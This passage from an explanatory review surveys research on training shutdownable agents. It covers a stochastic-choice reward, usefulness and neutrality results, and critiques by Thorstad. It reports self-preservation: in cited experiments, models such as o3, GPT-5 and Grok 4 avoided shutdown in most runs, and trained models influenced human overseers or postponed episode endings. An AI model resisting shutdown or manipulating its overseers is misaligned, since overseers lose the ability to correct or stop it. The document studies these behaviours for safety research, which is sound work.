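Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents and tested it on simple agents in one grid world. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used it with neural networks. Their agents collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button postponed the end. An agent played the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and received

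λ^{a − (i−1)/k} × c/m

for a coin of value c on run i. Here a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths and m is the highest total value it could have collected in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has already made two long runs has its third long run multiplied by 0.9, while a short run would be multiplied by 1.11. Because it can't remember what it chose before, the best policy is to choose each length half the time.

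The table gives results on test environments that the agents hadn't seen in training. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it chose between lengths, and is 1 for an even split between two.

| Agent | Usefulness with ordinary rewards | Usefulness with the new reward | Neutrality with ordinary rewards | Neutrality with the new reward |
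|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C, a related algorithm | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Language model, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduced overfitting, which would explain the higher usefulness of the first two agents. An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.747, so these agents still leaned towards one length in many grids.

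Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness does not count the coins an agent gives up by stopping early. Even if a longer run offers a thousand times as many coins, the neutral agent chooses the short run half the time and gets the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total expected coins would better fit the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised them would prefer longer runs. They cite Thornley's argument that agents following the rule for uncertain situations can still be useful, and plan to test it.

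The language model was also tested on 100 prompts in which it could gain more expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for the model trained on ordinary rewards. A model that had learned the rule for uncertain situations should almost never do so. Random choice between the two options would give a rate similar to 47%, so the first model may have learned to randomise without learning to avoid influencing shutdown.

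Later results are somewhat stronger. The post *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then testing them on prompts where influencing shutdown had a cost. It reports that Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown was 0.62 before the training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of prompts before the training and on 1% afterwards. Both models still assigned a substantial probability to influencing shutdown, which matters for a system that makes the choice many times.

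### The end of an episode and the end of an agent

Most agents never encounter anything like a shutdown in training, because a fall in a simulator leads only to a reset. A walker's network receives the body's position and movement as input, but nothing about the computer's power switch. A Hopper that has learned not to fall has therefore learned which postures lead to less reward. It could not have learned that someone could switch it off, and it has no action that would prevent this.

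The same limitation applies to negative rewards. Kobayashi's agents learned to let a pendulum fall, but that is no reason to expect them to use an off switch they had never encountered. AIXI differs because it plans with a model of its whole environment, which can include the switch and what happens after it is used. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently from their idealised ones.

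Conitzer cites the curiosity-driven game agents as experimental support for the worry about shutdown. But those agents had only learned to avoid being reset to the game's familiar opening, which is weak evidence about how they would respond to a permanent end.

Agents can learn to postpone an ending that they can observe and influence. In Cullen and colleagues' test, the language model trained on ordinary rewards chose to press the delay button in all 1,000 prompts because this let it reach a more valuable coin. The rewards included no bonus for staying alive. The agents that learned to avoid a supervisor's emergency stops had also experienced those stops throughout training. In both cases, the "shutdown" only ended a training run.

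Whether such behaviour would carry over to a real off switch depends on how agents generalise. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent that has learned some reward function consistent with its training, which doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown a worse choice, provided that γ is high enough. With many such states, most of the possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

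The conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown requires all these reward functions to be equally likely. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained models generalize to unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that has learned to decline invitations to steal will usually decline a new one.

Tests on language models give some direct evidence. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan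 and Neel Nanda, three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how or why to shut down.

The idea that the models were trying to finish an assigned task explains these results better than the idea that they had learned to value their own continuation. The results don't rule out a weaker tendency to value continuation that clear instructions can override. Thorstad also notes that the experiment covered only one task, in which continuing would have caused no significant harm.
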